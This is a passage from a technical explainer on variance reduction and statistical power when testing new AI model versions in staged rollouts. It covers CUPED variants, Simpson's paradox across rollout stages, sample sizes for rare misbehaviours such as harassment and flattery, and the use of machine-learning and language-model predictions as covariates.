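With slopes of 0.6 and 0.2 and an even split, either method would have cut the variance by 16%.

The risk that ordinary regression does harm falls as the rollout grows. When 5% of users have the new model, ordinary regression does harm only if the old model's slope is at least 2.2 times the new model's. This threshold rises to 2.4 times at 10% and five times at 25%. Once a third of users have the new model, ordinary regression cannot do harm if both slopes are positive.

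Ordinary regression adjustment does worse when the slopes in the two arms have opposite signs. In a simulation that Lin designed to be difficult for regression, the slopes were 1.06 and −0.73. With 750 of the 1,000 subjects in one arm, the standard deviation of the estimate was 0.093 with no adjustment, 0.171 with ordinary regression and 0.081 with a separate slope for each arm.

### Why a new model may change the slope

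As Lin pointed out, the gap between the slopes, $\theta_1-\theta_0$, is also the slope from regressing the treatment effect on the covariate. The two slopes are equal only if the new model's effect has no linear relationship with users' past scores, which seems unlikely. Developers often train a new model to fix known faults in the old one, and the users who encountered a fault most often benefit most from the fix.

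Suppose the replies one user received last month scored 20 points above average for flattery. With a slope of 0.6, we would expect her score this month to be 12 points above average under the old model. If the new model's training removed most of the flattery that conversations like hers used to produce, her score might be only 4 points above average, a slope of 0.2.

A model that changes everyone's flattery by the same proportion changes the slope by that proportion too. A 60% cut is enough to make ordinary regression harmful at a 1% stage. If flattery doubles, ordinary regression still helps, though less than it could. The worrying case is a model that flatters everyone about equally, including people who rarely got flattery before. Average flattery rises while the slope falls towards zero, so ordinary regression adds noise when the model's behaviour has got worse.

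A slope fixed before the rollout has the same weakness. Regressing May scores on April scores gives the old model's slope, because everyone used the old model in both months. The developer can partly reduce this risk by fixing a smaller slope. With a slope of 0.3 instead of 0.6, adjustment still cuts the variance by 27% when the new model's slope is 0.6, and increases the variance only if that slope is below about 0.15.

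### Comparing the versions of CUPED

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing*, named the versions of CUPED that companies use. The names are slightly confusing, because the version that combines all users is called "full-sample", while "pooled-sample" means a single slope calculated from the covariances within each arm. The pooled-sample version divides each arm's covariance by the arm's size, so the small arm has the most weight in the slope.

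| Version | Slope applied to $D_X$ in large samples | Can it be less precise than no adjustment? |
|---|---|---|
| Full-sample | $p_1\theta_1+p_0\theta_0$ | Yes |
| Pooled-sample | $p_0\theta_1+p_1\theta_0$ | No |
| Split-sample (a slope for each arm) | $p_0\theta_1+p_1\theta_0$ | No |
| Regression with interactions | $p_0\theta_1+p_1\theta_0$ | No |

The split-sample version implicitly uses the best common slope. The treatment arm's covariate average differs from the overall average by $p_0D_X$, and the control arm's differs by $-p_1D_X$. Multiplying each difference by its arm's slope and subtracting the control result from the treatment result gives $(p_0\theta_1+p_1\theta_0)D_X$, so the common slope is $p_0\theta_1+p_1\theta_0$.

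In about 0.1% of experiments at ByteDance, the full-sample version of the adjustment gave a standard error more than three times as large as the plain difference in means did. The adjusted estimate would then need more than nine times as many users to match the precision of the unadjusted one. Zhang and colleagues attributed this risk to treatment effects that differ between users.

Different slopes alone probably cannot explain such a large increase, because the variance formula above shows that the standard error can at most double if outcomes vary equally in both arms. It can rise much further if outcomes vary far less in the small arm. For example, a new model might almost never flatter anyone, so that scores in its arm have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 20 and no longer depend on the user's history. With a million users and 1% treated, the difference in means has a standard error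 of about 0.03. The full-sample version subtracts predictions based on the old model from the new model's scores, which raises the standard error to about 0.12.

Milder losses are easier to overlook. In their 2025 paper, Zhang and colleagues repeated their test on real ByteDance data with only 30% of users treated. The difference in means detected the effect 47% of the time, compared with 63% for the full-sample version, 74% for the pooled-sample version and 75% for the corrected split-sample version. The three adjusted versions had been about equally powerful when users were split evenly.

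Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 explainer of Statsig's commercial product as evidence that Statsig uses the full-sample version. The explainer is weak evidence of what Statsig's original team does at OpenAI today.

The robust standard errors that Lin recommended also matter more when the arms are unequal. In another test on real data, Zhang and colleagues made outcomes noisier in one arm than in the other, with no true effect. With an even split, the robust and ordinary formulas both gave false alarms about 4% of the time. With 75% of users treated, the rate was 4.6% for the robust formula and 6.8% for the ordinary one. With 25% treated, the ordinary formula's standard errors were too large, and its false alarm rate was 2.3%. The ordinary formula gives standard errors that are too small when the smaller arm is the noisier one, which is likely early in a rollout if the new model behaves less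 consistently than the old.

### The cost of separate slopes

A separate slope for the treatment arm has to be estimated from the users in that arm. With 10,000 users and one well-behaved covariate, this adds almost no variance. Estimating *k* slopes from $n_1$ users increases the variance left after adjustment by a fraction of roughly $k/n_1$, so 20 covariates would add about 0.2%. If the first stage has only 200 testers, the same 20 covariates would add at least 10%, which could cancel the benefit of covariates that only weakly predict the outcome. According to *The Use of Covariate Adjustment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2023), covariates with little or no relation to the outcome can reduce precision in finite samples, and a cautious analyst would include only a few important ones.

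Extreme covariate values are a bigger problem. Suppose the covariate is the number of bad replies a user received last month, with a standard deviation of 2 among ordinary users, and one automated account received 1,000 more than average. Leverage measures, from 0 to 1, how strongly one observation can pull a fitted line. If the account is assigned to a treatment arm of 10,000 users, its leverage is about 0.96, so the account practically determines the slope. In the control arm of 990,000, its leverage would be about 0.2, which is still too high but much less damaging.

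*Regression adjustment in completely randomized experiments with a diverging number of covariates* (2018) proves that the large-sample guarantees for Lin's estimator depend on the largest leverage in the data. When every user has about the same leverage, the usual confidence intervals are valid as long as the number of covariates grows more slowly than the square root of the number of users.

The easiest remedy is to cap the covariate, for instance by counting anything above 20 bad replies as 20. This cannot bias the comparison if the developer sets the cap in advance, because the capped value still uses only data from before the split. *Regression adjustment in completely randomized experiments with many covariates* (2023) describes an earlier bias-corrected estimator that remained biased in simulations with many covariates and curved relationships. The estimator's inventors recommended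 trimming the covariates in practice.

*Unbiased Regression-Adjusted Estimation of Average Treatment Effects in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Abadie, Ghadiri and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more elaborate remedy, which adjusts each user's outcome with slopes estimated from all the other users. This removes the small-sample bias because no user's outcome affects their own adjustment. The method also uses ridge regression, which shrinks the slopes towards zero and limits the influence of extreme observations. In large samples it is as precise as Lin's estimator. Abadie and colleagues designed it for small trials, so it would suit a first stage with a few hundred testers better than one with 10,000 users.

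### Tyranny of the minority

Lin also suggested a way to get the best common slope from a single regression, by giving each arm a share of the total weight equal to the other arm's share of users. Each treated user gets a weight of $p_0/p_1$ and each control user a weight of $p_1/p_0$. At a 1% stage these weights are 99 and 1/99, so the treatment arm has 99% of the total weight and the fitted slope approaches $0.99\,\theta_1+0.01\,\theta_0$. Lin called this the "tyranny of the minority" estimator and showed that in large samples it is equivalent to using separate slopes.

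Later work has mostly supported the idea. *A Unified Theory of Regression Adjustment for Design-based Inference* (2018) proves that this choice of slope gives the lowest variance within a broad class of adjusted estimates. Lu and Liu (2025), in *Tyranny-of-the-Minority Regression Adjustment in Randomized Experiments*, found this choice more robust than Lin's regression with interactions, partly because it estimates each covariate's slope once instead of twice.

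Fu, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Regression adjustment in covariate-adaptive randomized experiments with missing covariates*, compared weighted and ordinary regression in simulations with 200 subjects. Weighted regression was more precise when two-thirds of the subjects were treated and there were seven covariates, two of them irrelevant. They recommend weighted regression when the arms differ in size and ordinary regression when they are equal.

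A two-to-one split is much less extreme than 99 to one, however. At 99 to one, the weighted slope again depends almost entirely on the treated users, and the automated account described above would still have a leverage of about 0.96. The weighted regression avoids estimating a second set of slopes, but the developer still has to cap the covariate.

### Sampling users before randomising them

ByteDance often chooses a random subset of users first, then randomises only those users between the arms. Zhang and colleagues call this two-stage sampling and say platforms use it to contain any damage and comply with legal limits on which users they may expose.

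A developer could do the same by selecting 2% of its users and giving half of them the new model. This still exposes 1% of users, and the arms are equal in size, so even the full-sample version is safe. But with a million users, the control arm would have 10,000 people instead of 990,000, which nearly doubles the variance of the difference in means. That may be acceptable if other experiments need the remaining users, or if grading their conversations costs too much.

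Two-stage sampling creates a problem for separate slopes. They compare each arm's covariate average with the average among the selected users, which would have been different if the platform had happened to select other people. The usual variance formula ignores this. If *f* is the fraction of all users selected, *n* is their number and $S_\tau^2$ is the variance of the treatment effect across users, the usual formula differs from the true variance by

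$$\frac{f\,S_\tau^2-(\theta_1-\theta_0)^2\,\mathrm{var}(X)}{n}$$

When everyone takes part, *f* is 1 and this is never negative, so the formula at worst overstates the variance. As *f* falls, the first term disappears and the formula understates the variance whenever the slopes differ. Adding the second term back corrects this, as it does when generalising to a wider population. The pooled-sample version needs no correction.

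ByteDance's test selected 10,000 users from 80,000 and split them evenly between the arms. The 95% intervals contained the true effect 94.3% of the time without the correction and 95.0% with it. For flattery scores with slopes of 0.6 and 0.2, leaving out the correction would understate the variance by about 5% with 20,000 selected users split evenly. With a million users and 1% treated, the variance would be understated by less than 0.2%, because the noise from the small arm is so much larger.

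A similar error can occur when a developer tests two candidate models at once. More than half of ByteDance's experiments have at least two treatment arms. If the analyst compares one candidate with the old model and calculates the overall covariate average from those two arms alone, the separate-slopes method again understates the variance. Zhang and colleagues found false alarms 9% of the time when the excluded third arm had a fifth of the users, and 18% of the time when it had half. Using the covariate average of all users in the experiment lowered the rate to about 4% and increased power.

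### Combining stages with different shares

If a rollout has gone through several stages, adding up all the data from each model and comparing the totals can show a large difference between two identical models.

Suppose a rollout has two stages of a million turns each, and the new model is exactly as likely as the old one to give a bad reply. The new model handles 1% of turns in the first stage and 50% in the second. Between the stages, the rate of bad replies doubles for both models, perhaps because a news event leads people to ask harder questions.

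| | New model: turns | Bad replies | Per 100,000 | Old model: turns | Bad replies | Per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 10,000 | 4 | 40 | 990,000 | 396 | 40 |
| Stage 2 | 500,000 | 400 | 80 | 500,000 | 400 | 80 |
| Total | 510,000 | 404 | 79 | 1,490,000 | 796 | 53 |

The two models have the same rate within each stage, but the new one looks 48% worse when the stages are combined. This is Simpson's paradox, and it arises because the second stage, which had a higher rate, supplied 98% of the new model's turns but only 34% of the old model's. The difference would be almost six standard errors from zero if turns were independent, and collecting more data would only make this false result look more certain.

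The error can also hide a real regression. Suppose the old model's rate had fallen from 80 to 40 per 100,000 between the stages, and the new model's rate was 50% higher in both. With the stages combined, the new model's rate would be 61 per 100,000 and the old model's 67, so the new model would look slightly safer.

Adjusting for users' past records does not solve this, because those records cannot predict a news event during the rollout. Estimating the difference within each stage and then taking a weighted average of the estimates does solve it, because within a stage assignment was random and both arms faced the same conditions. In the table, both differences are zero, so any weighted average is zero. Statisticians call this method poststratification when they apply it to subgroups of people. Lin notes that, conditional on the number of people from each subgroup in each arm, this estimate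 is unbiased, while the plain difference in means can be biased.

Weighting the two stages equally, because they had equal traffic, gives a standard error of about 10 bad replies per 100,000, most of it from the four bad replies in the first stage. Weighting each stage by $n\,p_1p_0$ gives the first stage only 4% of the weight and reduces the standard error to about 5.5. But if the new model's effect changes over time, the second estimate mostly reflects the effect in the later stage.

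The developer should also make any covariate adjustment separately within each stage, because the best common slope depends on the share of users treated. If the slope is 0.6 under the old model and 0.2 under the new one, the best common slope is about 0.2 in the first stage and 0.4 in the second. Many users will appear in both stages, which makes the two estimates correlated, so the developer should calculate the combined standard error by resampling whole users instead of treating the stages as separate experiments.

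## How much precision covariates add when the behaviour is rare

In the earlier examples, every user had a flattery score from 0 to 100. But many of the behaviours that worry developers most are yes-or-no events that hardly ever happen. A rollout needs far more data to detect a change in how often they happen, and covariates usually remove much less of the noise.

### How many turns a rollout needs

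Williams and colleagues published misbehaviour rates for the Thinking models of OpenAI's GPT-5 series in ChatGPT. Harassment, meaning abusive, hostile or threatening content, appeared in 56.0 of every 100,000 turns under GPT-5.2 and 63.4 under GPT-5.4. Emotional reliance, in which the model encourages a harmful dependency, rose from 12.6 to 32.1.

These rates come from successive deployments rather than a randomised test. The GPT-5.2 conversations date from December 2025 and January 2026, and the GPT-5.4 ones from two weeks in March, so the differences in rates combine the effect of the model with the effects of everything else that changed in between. Williams and colleagues found that rates often varied more within one deployment than from one deployment to the next. The rise in harassment may also be due to chance. With one graded turn from each of roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 and 700,000 GPT-5.4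 conversations, the difference of 7.4 has a standard error of about 6.

The rates are still useful for planning, because they show how common such behaviours are and how large a change might be. If $r_0$ is the rate under the old model and $r_1$ the rate under the new one, the number of turns needed in each arm for 80% power at the two-sided 5% level is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,r_0(1-r_0)+r_1(1-r_1)\,]}{(r_1-r_0)^2}$$

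This assumes that turns are independent, which is optimistic because many turns come from the same user. The table applies the formula to five of OpenAI's categories.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, per 100,000 turns | GPT-5.4, per 100,000 turns | Turns needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 206.8 | 11,000 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 32.1 | 92,000 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 322.3 | 155,000 |
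| Harassment | 56.0 | 63.4 | 1.7 million |
| Reinforcing delusional or manic beliefs | 3.5 | 5.2 | 2.4 million |

The size of the change matters more than the base rate. Emotional reliance is much rarer than harassment, but it more than doubled, so a test could detect the change with about a twentieth of the data needed for harassment. With 92,000 turns per arm, the developer would expect about 12 cases under the old model and 30 under the new one, so few that the formula is only approximate. For harassment, 1.7 million turns per arm would produce about 960 and 1,080 cases, and the difference would have a standard deviation of about 45 cases from chance alone.

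If only a share *q* of turns comes from the new model, the total needed is

$$N=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2}{(r_1-r_0)^2}\left[\frac{r_1(1-r_1)}{q}+\frac{r_0(1-r_0)}{1-q}\right]$$

At a 1% stage, detecting the harassment change takes about 92 million turns, compared with 3.4 million at an even split. Only about 920,000 of those turns come from the new model. A product with 100 million weekly users would have a million of them in the treatment arm, so it could collect that many turns quickly. Grading would be the expensive part, because OpenAI's graders were GPT-5 Thinking models running at high reasoning effort, and the control arm alone would contain about 91 million replies.

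### The ceiling on what covariates can explain

List, Muir and Sun (2022) showed that making the best use of covariates is purely a prediction problem. The adjustment with the lowest variance uses the expected outcome given everything known before randomisation, written $E[Y\mid X]$. This puts a limit on any adjustment, however sophisticated, because the variance of the outcome splits into two parts:

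$$\mathrm{var}(Y)=\mathrm{var}\big(E[Y\mid X]\big)+E\big[\mathrm{var}(Y\mid X)\big]$$

The covariates can account for the first part. The second is the variation among turns with identical covariates, and no function of *X* can remove it. The largest possible variance reduction is therefore

$$\frac{\mathrm{var}\big(E[Y\mid X]\big)}{\mathrm{var}(Y)}$$

For rare events this ceiling is very low, even when the covariates are good at finding risk. Suppose that 50 of every 100,000 turns contain harassment, and that the developer can identify in advance 1% of turns that will account for half of all cases. Most people would call that an excellent predictor, since a turn in the risky group is about 100 times as likely to go wrong as any other. But the rate in the risky group is still only 2.5%, and in the remaining 99% of turns it is about 0.025%. The variance of these predicted rates is

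$$0.01\times0.025^2+0.99\times0.0002525^2-0.0005^2\approx 6.1\times10^{-6}$$

The variance of the outcome is $0.0005\times0.9995$, or about $5.0\times10^{-4}$, so adjustment can remove only about 1.2% of it. The developer would gain as much precision by grading about 1.2% more turns.

The predictor fails because 97.5% of the risky turns go fine, and the covariates don't distinguish them from the rest. For a yes-or-no outcome, the ceiling on variance reduction equals the average predicted risk of the turns that went wrong (1.26% in the example) minus the average predicted risk of those that did not (0.05%). To cut the variance by a quarter, a developer would need covariates that gave the average bad turn a predicted risk of about 25%, and few prompts are that dangerous with a model that is fit to release.

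### Counting bad replies per user

Covariates can add more precision when the developer counts each user's bad replies over a period. Chance matters less in a total over many turns, so lasting differences between users account for more of the variation.

A standard model for such counts is the gamma-Poisson. Each user has a personal rate of bad replies, and these rates follow a skewed gamma distribution across users. Given that rate, the count in any period varies by chance as a Poisson variable, whose variance equals its mean. Let λ be the average count per user and *c* the squared coefficient of variation of the personal rates, which is their variance divided by the square of their mean. The count *Y* during the rollout and the count *X* in an equally long period before it then satisfy

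$$\mathrm{var}(Y)=\mathrm{var}(X)=\lambda+c\lambda^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{cov}(X,Y)=c\lambda^2$$

The λ term is Poisson noise, which is independent in the two periods. The $c\lambda^2$ term comes from the personal rates, which are the same in both. The correlation is

$$\rho=\frac{c\lambda}{1+c\lambda}$$

and the variance reduction is its square.

When *c* = 20, risk is very unevenly distributed, and the 1% of users most at risk account for more than a third of all bad replies on average. If the rate is 50 per 100,000 turns and each user has 100 turns in each period, λ is 0.05 and $c\lambda$ is 1, so the correlation is 0.5 and past counts remove 25% of the variance. With 10 turns per user, the correlation falls to 0.09 and past counts remove less than 1% of the variance.

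| Turns per user in each period | Variance compared with independent turns | Reduction from one past period | Reduction from six past periods | Ceiling if personal rates were known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 times | 0.8% | 3% | 9% |
| 30 | 1.3 times | 5% | 15% | 23% |
| 100 | 2 times | 25% | 43% | 50% |
| 300 | 4 times | 56% | 71% | 75% |

The second column shows that adjustment removes only part of the extra noise that comes from assigning whole users to arms. Past counts predict future counts only because some users get far more bad replies than others, and this same unevenness creates the extra noise. With 100 turns per user, the variance is twice what the formula for independent turns gives, and adjustment reduces it to 1.5 times. Even knowing every user's rate perfectly would only reduce it to the independent-turn figure.

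In the harassment example, if the new model raises everyone's rate in the same proportion, then with 100 turns per user and *c* = 20 the developer needs about 3.8 million turns per arm without adjustment and 2.7 million with it. Adjustment saves more than a million turns per arm, but a developer who planned for 1.7 million would have too few either way.

These results depend on several assumptions:

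- Every user sends the same number of turns in both periods. In practice, a few heavy users would supply much of the data.
- Each user's personal rate stays the same over time. If people move on to other topics, old counts predict less, and the gain from six periods of history shrinks most.
- Bad replies to the same user are independent once we know the user's rate. One long conversation that goes wrong on every turn would break this assumption and add noise that past counts cannot predict.
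- The value of 20 for *c* is an illustration, not a measurement. With 100 turns per user, past counts would remove only 4% of the variance if *c* were 5, and 64% if it were 80.

The choice of a gamma distribution matters little, because the formula for ρ uses only the mean and variance of the personal rates. A developer can also skip the statistical model and measure ρ directly from past months' data, as with the flattery scores.

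In the search-ranking trial that Arbour and colleagues analysed, about 70% of users had no successful conversion during the month and 93% had at most one. Adjusting for each user's count from before the experiment removed 15.5% of the variance, which implies a correlation of about 0.39 between the counts before and during it. Conversions were far more common than harassment is in ChatGPT, so a safety metric with the same number of turns per user would probably gain less precision, unless its bad replies were much more concentrated in a few users.

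### What adjustment achieved in real trials

Shao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *How should covariates be handled in randomized trials?*, reanalysed public data from 50 biomedical trials with 29,094 participants in total. The trials gave 574 comparisons between a treatment and a control, 445 on continuous outcomes and 129 on binary ones. The researchers combined six adjustment methods with three ways of choosing covariates: every available one, the three most correlated with the outcome, or a standard set such as age, sex, weight and the baseline value of the outcome.

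The median variance reduction was 13.3% for continuous outcomes and 4.6% for binary ones, which improves precision as much as adding about 15% and 5% more participants. The best-performing simple approach for binary outcomes, ordinary linear regression with the standard covariates, reduced the variance by a median of 10.6%.

Social experiments have shown larger gains. According to Arbour and colleagues, Schochet's *Is Regression Adjustment Supported by the Neyman Model for Causal Inference?* found a median reduction of roughly 25% across eight large experiments, ranging from less than 10% to more than 50% depending on the outcome. This appears to be the review of social-policy experiments that Lin cited.

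Neither review is a good guide to a rare misbehaviour. The trials in Shao and colleagues' collection averaged about 580 participants, and the largest had 6,030. At a rate of 50 per 100,000, even the largest would have only three events on average, so most of the binary outcomes in the collection must have been far more common. The collection was also a convenience sample, and many of the 574 comparisons came from the same trials. A developer might reasonably treat 5% as optimistic for a rare label on individual turns, and 13% to 25% as plausible for a severity score or counts from heavy users.

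Small gains in precision can still change a conclusion. For continuous outcomes, linear regression on all the covariates had a 17% chance of making a result statistically significant when the unadjusted comparison was not, and a 4% chance of the reverse. Shao and colleagues note that some of the results that lost significance may have been false positives caused by a chance imbalance, as in the flattery example.

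### Other ways to gain power

Adjustment takes almost no extra work once a developer has the records, so there is little reason to skip it. For rare behaviours, though, the choice of what to grade often matters more.

The simplest option is to grade more turns, preferably spread across many users. Under the gamma-Poisson assumptions above, grading 100 turns from each user gives twice the variance of independent turns, while grading 10 from each gives only 1.1 times. A developer who can grade a million turns per arm should therefore take 10 from each of 100,000 users rather than 100 from each of 10,000. This lowers the variance by 45%, compared with 25% from covariate adjustment of the 10,000-user sample. Spreading the turns is less useful at the start of a rollout, when the treatment arm may not have that many users.

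At a 1% stage, the developer also does not need to grade the whole control arm. If it grades five control turns for every treated one, it can detect the harassment change with 1.1 million treated turns and 5.3 million control turns. Grading the whole control arm would reduce the treated turns needed to 920,000 but require grading 85 million more turns overall.

Another option is to grade risky contexts more often than others and then correct for the oversampling. Williams and colleagues propose this for forecasting failures too rare to appear in an ordinary sample, such as one that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A randomised test would need about 235 million conversations in each arm to detect that rate doubling.

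The method works well in the earlier example, where 1% of turns contain half of all harassment. If the developer can grade only a small fraction of its traffic, it gets the most precise estimate by drawing about 9% of the graded turns from the risky 1%. It then weights each graded turn by the inverse of its chance of selection, so that the risky turns again count for 1% of the total. This cuts the variance by about 40%, whereas using the same information as a covariate cuts it by 1.2%.

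The difference is so large because risky turns contribute half the noise in a random sample. Grading nine times as many of them cuts their contribution to about a ninth, and grading slightly fewer ordinary turns adds little noise. Adjustment only corrects for one arm having more risky turns than the other, which accounts for a tiny part of the noise.

If the developer spent half its budget on the risky group, the extra noise from grading fewer ordinary turns would cancel the entire gain. Giving the risky group a smaller share also protects against surprises, because a new model may begin to fail in contexts that used to be safe. The method has no benefit if the developer already grades every turn. One advantage over adjustment is that the developer can choose turns based on the prompts users write during the rollout. As long as every turn has a known, nonzero chance of selection, the weighted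 rate in each arm is still a fair estimate of that arm's true rate.

The developer could also ask the grader for a severity score instead of a yes-or-no label. A label loses a lot of information because mildly rude and polite replies both count as "no". Suppose severity scores follow a bell curve, harassment means any score above a fixed cut-off, and the new model shifts every score up by the same amount. The shift that raises harassment from 56.0 to 63.4 per 100,000 is only 0.035 standard deviations, but the developer could detect it in the average score with about 13,000 turns per arm instead of 1.7 million.

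Covariates also usually predict scores better than they predict binary outcomes. In simulations, Arbour and colleagues found that adjustment helped less when they turned a continuous outcome into a binary one, because cases close to the cut-off could easily fall on either side of it.

However, assuming a bell curve makes this option look better than it is, because most replies contain no trace of harassment and would score zero. If a new model became abusive in one narrow situation, so that another 7.4 replies in every 100,000 went from 0 to 100, the average would rise by less than 0.01 points and the test would almost certainly miss it. A model that became slightly curt with everybody would raise the average much more without harassing anyone. A severity score is therefore a good early warning of broad changes in behaviour, but the developer still needs the label to measure harm. Both the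 score and the label depend on the accuracy of the grader.

### Logistic regression and the average effect

Analysts often use logistic regression for yes-or-no outcomes. It models the odds of an event, which are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. If *r* is the probability of a bad reply, *T* is 1 under the new model and 0 under the old, and *X* is the covariate, the equation is

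$$\log\frac{r}{1-r}=\alpha+\beta T+\gamma X$$

The coefficient β is the change in the log odds for cases with the same value of *X*. It is not the average treatment effect, which is a difference between two rates.

Suppose the new model multiplies the odds of harassment by 1.5 in every context, so that β is log 1.5, or about 0.41. In the risky 1% of turns, the rate rises by about 1,200 per 100,000, from 2,500 to 3,704. In the other 99%, it rises by about 13 per 100,000, from 25 to 38. The average effect across all turns is 24.5 per 100,000, which can't be calculated from β alone.

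Adding a covariate can also change the coefficient, even if the two arms are perfectly balanced. In a hypothetical example with a common outcome, half of users have a 10% chance of receiving at least one flattering reply in a week under the old model, and the other half have a 90% chance. The new model triples the odds for everyone, so the chances become 25% and 96%, and the overall rate rises from 50% to 61%. A regression that includes the type of user gives an odds ratio of 3, and one that leaves it out gives about 1.5. When the outcome is rare, the two odds ratios are nearly equal, as in the harassment example, where they are 1.50 and 1.49.

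Standardisation, which statisticians also call g-computation, recovers the average effect. The analyst fits the logistic regression and uses it to predict the probability of a bad reply for every user in the experiment as if they had the new model, whichever one they really had. The analyst then predicts the same probabilities as if everyone had the old model, and subtracts one average from the other:

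$$\hat\tau=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat r(1,X_i)-\hat r(0,X_i)\right]$$

Here $\hat r(1,X_i)$ and $\hat r(0,X_i)$ are the predicted probabilities for user *i* under the new and old models. Lin described his estimator the same way, but with a straight line for each arm instead of the logistic curve.

The logistic model does not have to be correct. The usual fitting method makes the average predicted probability in each arm equal to the rate observed there, so the standardised estimate differs from the difference in means only when the arms' covariates differ. Arbour and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, with a suitable extension, such estimates keep the robustness of linear regression. These estimates equal the difference in means when the covariates predict nothing. The same approach works for counts per user, with Poisson regression.

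Standardisation does not raise the maximum achievable precision, and logistic regression can fail when events are rare. If no user in a category received a bad reply, the best-fitting coefficient for that category is minus infinity and the software may fail. Shao and colleagues found that standardised logistic regression was about as precise as linear regression, but with all the covariates it returned no result for 4% of binary comparisons, mostly those with sparse outcomes. It never failed with only the standard set of covariates, and linear regression never failed with any set.

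A test of emotional reliance with 92,000 turns per arm would have only about 40 cases in total, so a model with 20 covariates would have about two cases per coefficient. Linear regression with robust standard errors and a few covariates chosen in advance is safer. It may predict a probability slightly below zero for some users, but this doesn't matter, because the estimate depends only on averages.

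## Using machine learning predictions as covariates

A developer usually knows much more about its users than one past score. It may know how often they write, what they ask about, which features they use and how often the old model misbehaved towards them in other ways. The developer can train a machine learning model to predict the outcome from a user's whole history, and use the prediction as a single covariate. Adding every fact to the regression separately would soon mean estimating too many slopes for a small treatment arm. By the earlier formula, a prediction that has correlation ρ with the outcome removes a share ρ² of the variance.

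In 2016, engineers at the search company Yandex used predictions from boosted decision trees as covariates. Boosted trees add up the predictions of many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before. Across a large set of real experiments on user loyalty, the engineers' best version cut variance by 63% on average and detected an effect in twice as many experiments.

### Training the predictor without biasing the comparison

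The simplest approach is to train the predictor on earlier months. For a June rollout, the developer trains it to predict May flattery scores from April records, then gives it May records to predict June scores. Guo, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning for Variance Reduction in Online Experiments*, point out that this prediction depends only on earlier data, so Lin's results apply to it as to any other covariate. But the developer needs past outcome data, and the predictions get worse if users' habits change.

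The predictor can also learn from the June outcomes themselves, but a flexible model may memorise the scores it trained on. If each user's prediction equals their actual score, adjusting for the prediction removes the whole difference between the arms and hides a real regression.

Cross-fitting prevents this by predicting each user's outcome with a model trained only on other users. Guo and colleagues, most of whom worked at Facebook, built it into a method called MLRATE:

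1. Split the users at random into two or more groups.
2. For each group, train a predictor on all the other groups.
3. Use that predictor to score the users it has not seen.
4. Run Lin's regression with interactions, using the score as the covariate.

In a chatbot experiment, the developer should split the data by user, not by turn. Otherwise the predictor could learn from some of a person's June turns and be tested on the same person's other June turns, and its score would carry information about which model that person used.

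The regression in the last step protects against a bad predictor. Guo and colleagues proved that Lin's large-sample guarantee still holds, so in large samples MLRATE is never less precise than the difference in means, however poor the predictions. Cross-fitting also keeps the reported gain from being overstated, since a model that has memorised its data appears to remove more variance than it does. Pankratev and Arora use cross-fitting for this reason when they combine several past periods into one prediction.

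### Gains at Facebook and in clinical trials

Guo and colleagues tested MLRATE on 48 Facebook metrics of engagement and app performance. For each metric, they drew about 400,000 users and split them into two arms that got the same product. They predicted a week's total from the previous three weeks of data on that metric and 20 to 100 related ones.

The variance was 72% to 74% lower on average than with the difference in means, but only 19% lower than with ordinary CUPED, which adjusts for the metric's own past value. Most of the benefit came from that adjustment. The extra gain varied by metric. For some metrics the confidence interval was less than half as wide as with the past value alone, but for one metric boosted trees did worse. A linear method did about as well as the trees, which suggests that the additional records mattered more than the ability to fit complicated relationships.

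Machine learning has done less well in clinical trials. In the 50 trials that Shao and colleagues reanalysed, two machine learning estimators were no more precise than simple regression. With binary outcomes, one failed to return a result in 8% to 12% of comparisons and the other in 3% to 4%. Both methods use cross-fitting, which can leave a training group with no cases when an event is rare.

A rollout with as many users as Facebook's tests can still have this problem, because the predictor learns mainly from the bad replies. At GPT-5.2's rate, a sample of 200,000 graded turns contains only about 112 cases of harassment. That is enough to train a simple predictor with a few inputs, but probably not one that takes whole conversations as input.

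### Adding an AI model's prediction

A large language model can predict what will happen to a person from a description of them, without any training cases. Arbour and colleagues argue that using such predictions in a randomised experiment needs no new statistical methods. The analyst can add them to an ordinary regression as another covariate.

The alternative is to subtract the raw prediction from each outcome and compare what is left, as the basic form of a popular method called prediction-powered inference does. This is also unbiased if the analyst makes the predictions without knowing who got which treatment, but it can increase the variance. If *M* is the prediction, the variance of what is left is

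$$\mathrm{var}(Y-M)=\mathrm{var}(Y)+\mathrm{var}(M)-2\,\mathrm{cov}(Y,M)$$

When *Y* and *M* have equal variances, the variance of *Y* − *M* is $2(1-\rho)\,\mathrm{var}(Y)$, which is smaller than the original variance only if ρ is above one half. Subtracting the whole prediction over-corrects in the same way as subtracting the whole starting gap in the flattery example. Regression avoids this by estimating how much of the prediction to subtract.

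| Correlation ρ | Variance after subtracting the raw prediction | Variance after regression adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +80% | −1% |
| 0.3 | +40% | −9% |
| 0.5 | no change | −25% |
| 0.7 | −40% | −49% |
| 0.9 | −80% | −81% |

Adding a useless prediction to a regression barely affects precision, because its slope comes out close to zero. A prediction can also be useful even if it is wrong on average. If an AI model overstates every user's risk by a factor of ten, the regression fits a slope one-tenth as large.

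Other researchers have proposed more specialised methods. *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* (2025) corrects the language model's predictions before using them, and *Efficient Randomized Experiments Using Foundation Models* (2025) combines predictions from several models. Arbour and colleagues consider both methods equivalent to regression adjustment in large randomised experiments, so a developer that already runs CUPED has little reason to switch.

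### How much the predictions helped

Arbour and colleagues tried AI predictions in four experiments. Two were surveys of 600 people each, testing whether people choose green energy or organ donation more often when it is the default. For each participant, GPT-5.4 read a profile of about 127,000 characters, based on 500 earlier survey questions, and predicted how that person would answer. The third experiment tested a marketing email on about 42,600 customers. The fourth was the search-ranking trial described earlier, in which OpenAI's reasoning model o3 read a summary of each user's activity over the last seven days and estimated how likely they were to convert.

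| Experiment | Conventional data alone | AI prediction alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green energy survey | 14% | 13.7% | 16% |
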